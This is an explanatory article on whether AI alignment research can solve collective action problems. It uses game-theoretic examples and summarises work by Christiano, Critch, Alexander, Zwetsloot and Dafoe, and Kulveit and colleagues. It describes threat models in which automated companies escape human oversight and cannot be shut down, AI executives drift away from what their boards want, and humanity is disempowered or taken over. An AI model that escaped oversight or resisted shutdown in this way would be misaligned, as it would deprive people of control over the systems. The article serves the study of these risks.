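# Alignment and coordination: can technical alignment research solve collective action problems in AI?

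## What it means to align a system and to coordinate its users

AI alignment is the field of research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people have for them. It grew out of the worry that a very capable system with the wrong aims could do great and perhaps permanent damage. Coordination is an older subject, with roots in economics and political theory, about how parties with separate interests can reach an outcome they all prefer when each has a reason to act otherwise. The two subjects meet because many companies and governments are competing to build powerful AI systems. A company might know how to make a safe system and still rush out an unsafe one because a rival is close behind. Or each company's system might serve that company well while their combined effect leaves everyone worse off. Researchers disagree about whether progress on alignment would remove such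 problems, ease them or leave them unchanged, and part of their disagreement is over what "alignment" and "coordination" mean.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

The best-known narrow definition of alignment comes from Paul Christiano, who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and later worked at the Alignment Research Center. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he described intent alignment, or alignment for short, as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". Here "you" means the operator, the person or organisation the system acts for.

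Alignment in this sense depends on what a system is trying to do. Christiano compares an aligned system to a human assistant who is trying their best to serve an employer. Suppose the assistant goes out to buy apples, believing that the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because they were trying to get what the employer wanted. An aligned system can likewise misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build a second system that is not aligned. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

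A system can also be aligned with an operator who wants bad things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that future general-purpose AI agents would pose catastrophic risks if misaligned, and that aligned ones would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. They think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid increasing the risk of misuse, but that many current techniques plausibly increase it.

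The term "operator" is also ambiguous. When a hacker asks a chatbot for help attacking a power grid, the operator could be the hacker who uses it or the company that developed it, and the two want different things. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, defines misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and it classes helping the hacker as misuse. The ambiguity matters little in most arguments about coordination, where the operator is a whole company or government.

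### From one system to many

Christiano's definition involves one system and one operator. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cover more cases by treating the relation between people and AI systems as delegation and naming each type by the number of humans, then the number of systems. In single/single delegation, one person, or one institution organised enough to act like one person, hands a task to one system. A firm that runs a fleet of AI agents is an example of single/multi delegation, and an alliance of states that shares one planning system would be an example of multi/single. In multi/multi delegation, many operators have many systems, all acting in the same world. Single-single alignment is the alignment of one system with one operator, the case that Christiano's definition fits most easily.

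Critch and Krueger expect that single/single arrangements will not last long, which they call the multiplicity thesis. Once one operator can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree over how to use it. Either way, the system ends up with several operators. The number of systems grows too, because the creators have a commercial reason to sell copies and rival groups have reasons to reproduce what they have seen the system do. Critch and Krueger conclude that progress on single/single delegation helps researchers who study the harder cases, but that releasing the resulting products can bring many systems into contact before anyone understands how they will interact.

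Critch and Krueger find the meaning of alignment fairly clear for one system and one person, but much less clear for many systems and many people. A group of systems might count as aligned when each serves its own operator, or only when the group as a whole does what the operators jointly want. These two standards require different behavior when the operators' interests conflict.

### Two firms with loyal advisers

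*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines a collective action problem as a situation in which all parties would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect (not do its part). The parties solve the problem by coordinating, which means reaching the outcome they jointly prefer and keeping to it, through agreement, law, shared standards or changed incentives.

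Suppose two firms, A and B, are developing the same kind of AI product. Each must choose to be careful, which means spending time on testing and safeguards, or fast, which means skipping most of that. If both are careful, each gets 3 points. If both are fast, neither gains an advantage and both products are riskier, so each gets 2. If one is fast while the other is careful, the fast firm captures most of the market and gets 4, and the careful firm gets 1.

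| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose each firm has an AI adviser that is perfectly aligned with it and makes no errors. The firms choose once, separately, and cannot make binding promises. A's adviser does not know what B will do, so it checks both possibilities. If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 4 from speed. If B is fast, A gets 1 from care and 2 from speed. Speed is better by one unit either way, so the adviser recommends it. B's adviser reaches the same conclusion, and both firms end up with 2 when both could have had 3. Better alignment with each firm would not change this, because each adviser already gave the right advice for its own firm.

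Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard story, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two arrested bank robbers sit in separate cells. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The dilemma can arise in a group whose members rationally pursue separate goals of any kind, including generous ones, though people often take it to be about selfishness. Two charities with different causes and the same pool of donors could face it.

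More trust between the firms would not help either. Let *p* be the probability A's adviser assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from care and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from speed. The payoff from speed is higher by 1 for every value of *p*, even when the adviser is certain that B will be careful.

The game changes if a firm that is fast alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers can tell the products apart and many of them prefer the careful one. If B is fast, A still does best by being fast, since 2 beats 1. But if B is careful, A now does best by being careful too, since 3 beats 2.5. Mutual care is now stable, meaning that neither firm gains by abandoning it alone, and mutual speed is stable as well. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.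 *The Stag Hunt: Cultivating Cooperation to Reap Rewards* explains that a hunter who trusts the other goes for the stag, while one who doubts the other settles for hare.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out a general condition that determines how much trust the firms need. A firm should cooperate when the expected value of cooperating exceeds that of defecting. Care is still worth 1 + 2*p*, but speed is now worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*. Care is worth more when 1.5*p* is greater than 1, so A must put *p*, the chance that B is careful, above two-thirds. An adviser with no information about B that put the chance at one half would still recommend speed, by 2.25 to 2. Firms that are both already careful can therefore stay that way, but firms that start out knowing nothing about each other may never both become careful.

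Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that five factors make cooperation more attractive. One is trust, and the other four are changes to the payoffs: a larger gain when both firms are careful, a smaller loss for a firm that is careful alone, a smaller prize for a firm that is fast alone, and a worse result when both are fast. These changes can substitute for trust. In the stag hunt above, raising the payoff for being careful alone from 1 to 1.5 lowers the trust a firm needs from two-thirds to one half.

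There is an exception, which matters if racing could end in disaster. If the lone fast firm's prize is 4 again and mutual speed is worth 0, firm A does better to be careful when B is fast (1 beats 0) and fast when B is careful (4 beats 3). In a game like this, trust does harm, because the surer A is that B will be careful, the more attractive it is for A to be fast.

Unlike the firms in this game, real firms choose degrees of care, choose repeatedly, and often cannot see what their rivals are doing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think repetition helps because it lets firms build trust and gives them retaliation to fear, so one-off games are probably too pessimistic. They also concede that being first may be worth little in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research, and in that case the 4 is too high. Drug companies also have reason to hurry, but there has been no similar race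 to the bottom in their industry. The three authors' best explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make firms bear the cost of unsafe products. In the original table, for example, a fine of more than 1 on any fast firm makes care the better choice whatever the rival does, so the firms don't need to trust each other.

### Four combinations

Loyal advisers can lead their firms into a bad outcome, so alignment and coordination can vary independently. There are examples of all four combinations, with each either present or absent.

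The internet comes close to having aligned systems and coordinated operators, if ordinary software can stand in for AI. Its machines belong to many competing owners and mostly do what their owners set them up to do. They work together because engineers agreed on common protocols through the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body with no formal hierarchy. Critch and Krueger mention this example as evidence for an optimistic view that people could manage powerful single/single systems by non-technical means.

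One proposed example of aligned systems without coordination is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Competing firms had programs trading on their behalf, and the crash resulted from the way those programs interacted. Most of the programs were presumably following their owners' strategies, but no owner had planned for the strategies' combined effect.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, supply a case of misalignment that coordination would not cure. A developer called Ted wants a program that screens job applicants without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program learns to use names, addresses and schools instead, and its decisions are biased anyway. Suppose that every employer in a city signed a pledge to hire without bias, kept to it, and used Ted's program. Coordination would be complete and the result would still be one that none of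 them wanted. (On Christiano's wording one could call this a mistake and not misalignment, since a simple screening program hardly "tries" to do anything. Korinek and Balwit class it as an alignment failure because the system does not achieve its operator's goal.)

Alignment and coordination both fail in a scenario from Critch and Krueger. Group A runs a powerful system that manages machine-learning development but lacks one key cognitive ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies it. Group A's system incorporates the algorithm and becomes what Critch and Krueger call prepotent, meaning that it can transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that people cannot stop it. Nobody has tried to align the resulting system because nobody set out to build it. Even if some members of each group saw the danger, local incentives might have led both groups to continue their work.

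Better alignment techniques could have fixed Ted's program but would have done little about the flash crash. Harms like the flash crash are what Shah and colleagues call structural risks. They arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing a single system's alignment would not have prevented them. Google DeepMind's technical strategy excludes these risks on the grounds that they are hard for a developer to address and often require new norms or institutions. Shah and colleagues add, however, that methods for aligning a model to any chosen target would help regulators.

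### How broad should "aligned" be?

Many people use "alignment" more broadly than Christiano does. Critch and Krueger allow a system to be aligned with a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on other people. This is close to Christiano's intent alignment. A system has social alignment when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system does what Mark wants, so its direct alignment is good, but its social alignment is poor.

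If "aligned" means aligned with humanity's interests, then the two firms' advisers were never aligned. An adviser that served both firms equally would go by their total payoff, which is 6 if both are careful, 5 if only one is and 4 if neither is. It would recommend care whatever the rival did, and the dilemma would vanish. But under this definition every failure of coordination would count as a failure of alignment, so the answer to whether alignment research can solve collective action problems would be trivially yes.

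The broad definition cannot get anyone to install such an adviser. Suppose that each firm chooses either a loyal adviser or a public-spirited one, and then does what it recommends. If both choose public-spirited advisers, each firm gets 3. If both choose loyal ones, each gets 2. If they choose differently, the firm with the loyal adviser gets 4 and the other gets 1. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, so the firms face the same collective action problem in choosing an adviser that they faced in choosing a speed. Korinek and Balwit reach a compatible view from welfare economics. They argue that direct alignment mostly needs better implementation, while social alignment generally needs outside intervention because the interests of the individual and the group conflict.

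In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) separates the technical problem of making a system follow a set of aims from the normative problem of choosing them. He also gives the fullest list of what a system might be aligned with, and finds a problem with each of its six candidates. He does not discuss the two firms, but his list is easy to apply to their original game.

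| Target | The system does... | Gabriel's worry | Advice to firm A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I tell it to do | King Midas got exactly what he asked for | Fast, if told to maximise A's payoff |
| Expressed intentions | what I mean it to do | I may intend something foolish or harmful | Fast |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour suggests I prefer | People choose things that harm them, and learn to expect too little | Fast |
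| Informed preferences | what I would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt others | Fast |
| Interests | what is objectively good for me | Theft may be in my interest without my being entitled to steal | Fast |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Which values, and who picks them? | Depends on whose values |

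Moving down the list protects the operator from machines that follow instructions too literally, from bad information and from self-harm. It doesn't change the advice to the two firms until the last line, because a fully rational and informed firm still prefers to be fast. Gabriel does remark that a system which responded to human interests in a group setting would be less likely to harm other people, so "interests" could also change the advice if the term covered more than the operator's interests. The advice changes when the system considers more people's aims, rather than when it interprets one party's aims more subtly.

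*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) finds that alignment research has tended to concentrate on a single human operator, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still treats it as an open question whether developers should consider anyone besides the user. If they should, someone has to decide between people's competing interests. Gabriel proposes looking for fair procedures by which people who disagree about morality could choose principles for AI, rather than first trying to find the one true moral theory. The forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) doubts that a system can easily be aligned with "humans in general" when humans are not aligned with each other. On either view, people would have to agree on a good deal before engineers could build a socially aligned system, so the broad definition of alignment presupposes some of the coordination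 it is supposed to produce.

The narrow definition also has critics, some of whom suspect that it lowers the priority of whatever it leaves out, such as helping people understand their own values or protecting them from manipulation. Christiano has agreed that a definition should not settle research priorities, and he treats part of the choice as a matter of labelling. He told Filan that if a fast-moving civilisation run largely by AI systems blundered into a nuclear war, one could classify that as an AI risk or as another coordination problem, just as one could blame today's nuclear weapons on the industrial revolution. But the narrow definition at least leaves the main question open, because systems that serve only their operators might still help those operators make and keep agreements, or might make the rivalry worse.

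One online exchange shows how much disagreement the word "alignment" can cause. An essayist argued that three problems would remain even if researchers solved alignment perfectly: pressure to deploy early, the power that would fall to whoever got advanced AI first, and the loss of ordinary people's economic leverage once machines did the work. A commenter disputed all three, arguing on the economic point that an AI aligned with human values would use the world's resources for humanity's benefit. The essayist replied that the essay was about intent alignment, and that a system could serve its creators very well without being good for the world. The commenter then admitted using "alignment" in one sense for the race to deploy and in another for the economy. After that, the only question left in the economic dispute was whether the winner of the race would act in everyone's interest.

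The commenter and the essayist still disagreed about the race, because there they had used the word in the same sense. The commenter thought any firm with a working alignment method would use it, since an unaligned system would be at least as dangerous to the firm as losing the race. In the two-firm example, the commenter thinks a firm that rushes ahead alone gets far less than 4, while the essayist thinks firms will keep behaving as if they would get the full 4.

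## The case that collective action is the larger problem

Some researchers expect AI to go badly even if every developer learns to build systems that serve their operators well. They think most of the danger comes from competition among operators, which pushes each of them towards choices that none would make if they were deciding for everyone. The idea is older than the current AI industry, and its best-known statement is in a blog essay mostly about other subjects.

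### Traps that nobody designed

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) who perpetuates a system that everyone hates. His answer, "Moloch", comes from an Allen Ginsberg poem in which an ancient demon stands for modern civilisation. Alexander personifies the system so that the reader will notice how little it resembles a person, since nobody is in charge who could be persuaded or overthrown.

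His simplest example is an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. As long as people expect each other to obey, they obey to stay alive, and the shocks continue even though every citizen wants them to stop. This is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because the citizens only need a way to stop together. If they all stopped at once, none of them would have a reason to start again.

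Other traps in the essay are harder to leave. In one, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. They breed until the island holds as many as it can feed, and from then on some of every generation die. A sect that gives up art to spend longer searching for food loses slightly fewer members than the others, and after enough generations no rat makes art. This doesn't require any rat to compare payoffs, as the advisers did in the two-firm game, because the rats that keep making art leave fewer descendants. Perfect loyalty in an AI system would not protect against this kind of selection, which acts on the system's operators. A firm whose owners care about safety, and whose AI faithfully delivers it, can still lose its market to a firm whose owners don't.

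Alexander collects fourteen cases, including arms races, cancer and the US Congress. In the more intense cases, competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value. Those who do prosper, and the rest copy them or fail, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody has an edge.

Alexander argues that four things have kept competition from destroying everything people care about. Resources sometimes outrun population for a while. Bodies have limits, so a slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Many competitions reward pleasing people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let quality fall too far, or Americans will stop buying, and can't let wages fall too far, or Ethiopians will stop picking. And people coordinate by making and enforcing agreements. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three. Once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply than a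 person, the plantation has no reason to keep the pickers content. That leaves coordination, but the people who staff governments and other coordinating bodies compete for office and status, so they face competitive traps of their own.

Alexander hopes that a well-aligned AI will be the remedy. He thinks alignment could solve collective action problems in a unipolar world, where one superintelligent system with human values gets far enough ahead of everyone else to suppress all competition permanently. He expects disaster in a multipolar world, where several systems reach that level together.

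Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* disputes the pessimism. Alexander appears to assume that everyone is 100% selfish, and on Nintil's view the outlook improves considerably if the figure is only 95%. How much it improves depends on the size of the temptation. Suppose a firm in the original two-firm game gives 95% of its concern to its own payoff and 5% to its rival's. Against a careful rival, it still values speed at 3.85 and care at 3, and it would prefer care only if its concern for the rival exceeded one-third. But if the payoff for being fast alone were 3.1 instead of 4, the same 5% would be just enough to keep two careful firms careful. A little kindness can therefore outweigh a weak temptation, though it helps less in the case of the rats, where the kinder ones die out first.

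### Steep slopes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, brought a more sober version of the idea into AI policy. Analysts at the time mostly sorted potential harms from AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain, and both suggest a remedy aimed at one party, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use it. This perspective assumes that in many situations, changing one party's behaviour would barely change the risk. They suggest that when studying an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the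 snow.

Their historical illustration is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and one prominent interpretation is that this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive states into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If that interpretation is right, the railways helped cause a catastrophe while working as intended. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting.

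Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best evidence that incentives can make technology less safe is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

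The crash shows that commercial pressure can lead engineers to disable a working safety system. It is weaker evidence that changing one party makes no difference, since one firm could have left its brake enabled. Better engineering might also have helped, because the engineers would have had less reason to disable a brake with fewer false alarms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that more and better engineers might have made a difference, and claim only that technical improvements are not enough by themselves.

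Regulation and liability can change such incentives within a country, but no authority exists to impose them between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating "at machine speed". They still find some hope in the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which rivals agreed on once they saw the risk as shared.

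### The production web

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, made the argument much more specific in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch describes several scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or system is the cause. He attributes these outcomes to robust agent-agnostic processes, or RAAPs, which involve many agents and tend to run their course whichever agents carry out the steps.

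A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agnostic about which agent plays which role, because whoever happens to be in front chooses the path and the others follow. Critch infers that someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that person to break away. Likewise, aligning or shutting down one AI company might be harder and achieve less than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

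In the first story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing firms turn it into software that advises managers. The managers soon let it run their staff directly. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, begin to trade mainly with one another, until this network, the production web, can operate without outside input. Its human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and its goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies drop banks for digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Lawsuits fail because courts look for harm to consumers, who are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies no longer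 serve them, the facilities are too well defended, and too essential to people's basic needs, to shut down. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The second story has the same ending but starts with engineers. The first product is a coding assistant, which companies use to create negotiating software, and the tool that automates management comes later.

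In the third version, people resist more. Banks automate themselves to keep pace and stay in business. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend, why they spend it and how society will benefit. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose their importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Critch also wrote a fast version, in which a firm releases automated bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Within 150 days, the resulting organisations have deals with almost every major company.

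Critch compares competitive pressure in these stories to a control loop, which corrects departures from a course as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Competition favours faster production and eliminates slower production, including production by people. A company that keeps its human managers loses customers to others, and if banks stay slow, companies find a substitute for them. Someone who has identified the loop can therefore predict that automated systems will replace people, even without knowing which jobs will go first. Removing one company leaves the loop intact, since another will take over its role.

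Readers can use the three stories to test whether changing a detail would make their shared ending less believable, but three stories by one author are not evidence that the ending is likely. The third is the most useful for this test because the regulators act and still lose. Its weak point is the step where countries with strict rules give in. That step is plausible if countries with looser rules gain a great deal and the danger is hard to see, but much less plausible if governments can see where the process is heading.

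Critch still sees value in work on individual systems. He thinks making every agent strongly averse to human extinction and reducing the pressure to compete are both valuable, and arguably both necessary. Reducing that pressure is a problem in mechanism design, the study of rules under which participants with separate interests produce a good result. Some RAAPs are beneficial, however. Critch endorses a proposal for market-like competition among regulators, which might keep up with fast technology better than a single agency could, and recommends studying the organisations that run hazardous operations with very few failures.

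The concept of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) overlaps with structural risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats one idea in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's framework as essentially the same as a RAAP. It also warns that if "structural" means only that structural causes are especially important, the category has vague boundaries. The Uber crash, for example, was both an accident and a product of competition.

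### How well aligned are these companies?

The production web can look like a failure of ordinary alignment, because the companies' true objectives are opaque sets of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the software. Paul Christiano and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy both objected that such companies are not serving their own shareholders, a failure that single-single alignment should prevent.

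Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and added a step that the stories leave out. A company's automated chief executive starts out well aligned and meets the board regularly so that the board can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to check in less often. The system may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board insists. Every board would prefer that all of them stopped doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. At each step the system follows the board's actual instructions, yet the company moves further from what the board would want on reflection.

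Small imperfections also add up when there are enough decisions. In an earlier post Critch worked out what it would take for a million operations, such as a person handing a task to an AI system, to pass without one catastrophic error. To be even 55% confident of that, one would need to be about 99.99994% sure of each operation. (This treats the errors as independent. If a million copies of a system share the same strengths and flaws, the sum comes out differently.)

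Critch's argument depends on AI systems being good enough that firms hand over their decisions, but flawed enough that errors accumulate once people stop checking. The systems don't have to plot against people. Companies that stop checking must also gain a large advantage over those that continue. If careful companies lost only a little growth, they could stay in business and would face no pressure to copy the careless ones.

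Dasdan (2025), in the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, tries to show that the pressure is strong. His five conditions for a "structural tragedy" describe a many-player prisoner's dilemma in which agreements are hard to enforce. He finds all five both in firms that turn productivity gains into more output instead of shorter hours and in AI development, and he rates the governance of transformative AI as far harder than nuclear arms control. But one of the conditions is that the harmful choice always has the higher payoff, and much of the dispute is over whether that is true. In the two-firm game, a modest change in payoffs was enough to make care stable. Dasdan also cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Armies at war are among the least likely parties to agree on restraint,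 so the case is weak evidence about companies or states at peace.

In Critch's "flash war" scenario, two countries develop AI that monitors foreign arsenals, each hoping to deter the other from attacking. In one version, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically, with total destruction, whenever it perceives an attack. In the other, people watch the system's output and have public orders to retaliate in the same way. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions and everybody dies. Having people involved doesn't prevent this because they have orders to act on what the system reports.

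The war in this story could happen even if every system were perfectly aligned in Christiano's sense, because no system needs goals of its own. It requires only a false alarm and two governments that have committed themselves to a catastrophic response. Critch grants that one could call the war an accident and that more reliable detection would make it less likely, but insists that deterring threats with threats is also an essential cause. That seems right, because a more reliable detector only lowers the risk from each year of standoff, while an agreement to end the standoff removes it.

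Critch thinks such outcomes are more likely than a takeover by one actor. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would each gradually loosen control over their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance that one actor would take over the world. Both figures are personal judgements. He had lowered them over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss the harms of their work and governments had become more willing to regulate.

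### What Critch concluded for research

If competition is the larger danger, researchers might do more good outside alignment. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rated ten existing fields on how helpful further contributions would be in preventing catastrophes comparable to human extinction. He also rated how much a researcher worried about extinction would learn from each field, and how neglected it was, meaning how far its technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary. He called the scores entirely subjective.

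| Field | People / AI systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | None / one | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent foundations (theory of decision-making agents) | None / one | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | None / many | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Preference learning | One / one | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Side-effect minimisation | One / one | 4 | 4 | 5 |
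| Human-robot interaction | One / one | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Interpretability | One / one | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Fairness | Many / one | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Many / one | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Accountability | Many / many | 8 | 3 | 7 |

*All scores are out of 10.*

Critch discusses alignment under preference learning, the study of how machines can learn what people want, instead of giving it a separate row. He judges it unhelpful for the same reasons as preference learning. Companies already have strong commercial motives to make systems that do what customers ask, so progress brings powerful systems to market sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties on their use.

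This reasoning depends on how companies decide when to release a product. In a later reply about robustness research, Critch said he thinks of reliability as roughly the only factor in that decision. If a company releases its product as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, better research leads to an earlier release but not a safer product. If companies instead weigh reliability against speed or cost, some of the improvement makes the product safer, and the low score for alignment becomes harder to defend.

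Critch expected preference learning to take off in the 2020s, and it became a standard part of how companies train chatbots. That supports his view that the field would not lack effort, but it doesn't settle whether the effort made the world less safe.

Fields that involve many agents do not always score higher in the table. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems to interact, gets only 2 for helpfulness. Critch expects companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and worries that machines that become very good at cooperating with each other could leave people out. Interpretability, the study of how to make a system's reasoning understandable, gets 8 although it usually concerns one system and one person. One reason is that companies and countries that rely heavily on AI may become opaque to each other, and seeing how a rival's systems work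 would make agreements easier to reach.

Computational social choice uses algorithms to turn individual preferences into group decisions. It scores well because Critch expects that somebody will have to decide what the algorithms overseeing AI systems should enforce. In line with the multiplicity thesis, he predicts that developers will sell aligned systems widely, and that as the systems spread, society will become too fast and complicated for people to monitor. Other algorithms will then have to hold those systems to account. Critch thinks it would be a terrible idea to leave the question of what to enforce to future AI systems, since people who had not worked on it themselves could not tell whether the answers were reasonable.

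Such research would improve safety through what he calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure for technology to have or avoid certain effects on society. A company can more easily resist a proposed rule if nobody knows how to comply with it, and researchers can remove that excuse by publishing a working method in advance. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Christiano about the meaning of alignment, objected that many real demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective. Established firms, for instance, often capture their regulator and use it to keep competitors out. But he agreed that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably reduce the risk of extinction, because hardly anyone wants that outcome.

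Critch also rejects the remedy that Alexander hoped for. He thinks using aligned AI directly to govern other powerful technology would amount to trying to "take over the world in the name of making it safer", and he does not want to encourage many people to try. He would rather build systems that fit into society from the start. He argues that giving everyone a more capable and more loyal assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier, and could speed up a destructive process. Systems should also be transparent, and visibly fair and beneficial to people other than their users. Otherwise people will fight over what the systems are doing and whom they favour.

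### When institutions no longer need people

Alexander's coffee plantation treated its workers tolerably because it needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over all three without any sudden jump in AI capabilities, and without any AI system trying to seize power.

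Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why large institutions serve people as well as they do. They do so partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because they depend on human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and the customer has money to spend because somebody pays for the customer's work. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending made up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP had stayed near 60% for over a century.

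When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved into more complex ones, but AI may be able to do those too. Firms that keep strict human oversight would then be at a competitive disadvantage. Investors would prefer AI workers to people, because a company can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power, while a person needs years of training. Employing people also involves taxes and rules that have few equivalents for AI. Even the expectation of automation speeds it up, because people have less reason to train for jobs that may vanish, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire.

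As wages shrink, people have less power to strike or to spend. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps through investments or a basic income, while machines direct a growing share of the economy towards ends largely unrelated to human needs. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities in a nominally rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

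Replacing people's labour with AI also weakens their political influence, which would be their natural defence. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' labour less, so it has less incentive to represent them. It might also use AI to influence their beliefs, making it harder for them to organise. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and any success brings them more profit to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think these effects would reinforce each other and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop them.

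The argument holds only if AI becomes able to compete with people in nearly every role, including those of manager and official, and if human labour has been a main reason why institutions served people. The second condition is hard to test, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. States that depended on their people's work have still enslaved and murdered them, so the dependence was never much of a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues reply that it did set a limit, because a society that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, and an automated one might not. Many rich states treat retired people well even though they do little paid work, but retired people vote, and the taxes that support them come largely from people who work.

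The last condition is that the people who still hold power fail to act while they can. This is easier to believe when the process is slow and pleasant, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to look healthy by the usual measures for much of the process.

Who loses power depends partly on how well aligned the systems are. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. If that alignment were close to perfect, though, the machines would keep doing what their owners wanted, and power would pass from most people to those owners. That would be a disaster for the majority, but for all of humanity to be disempowered, the owners would have to lose control too. This might happen because AI work becomes too fast and complex to oversee, or because owners who insist on overseeing it lose out to those who don't, as Critch's boards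 feared. Either way, the owners lose control only if their unsupervised systems drift from what the owners want.

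## The case that aligning single systems comes first

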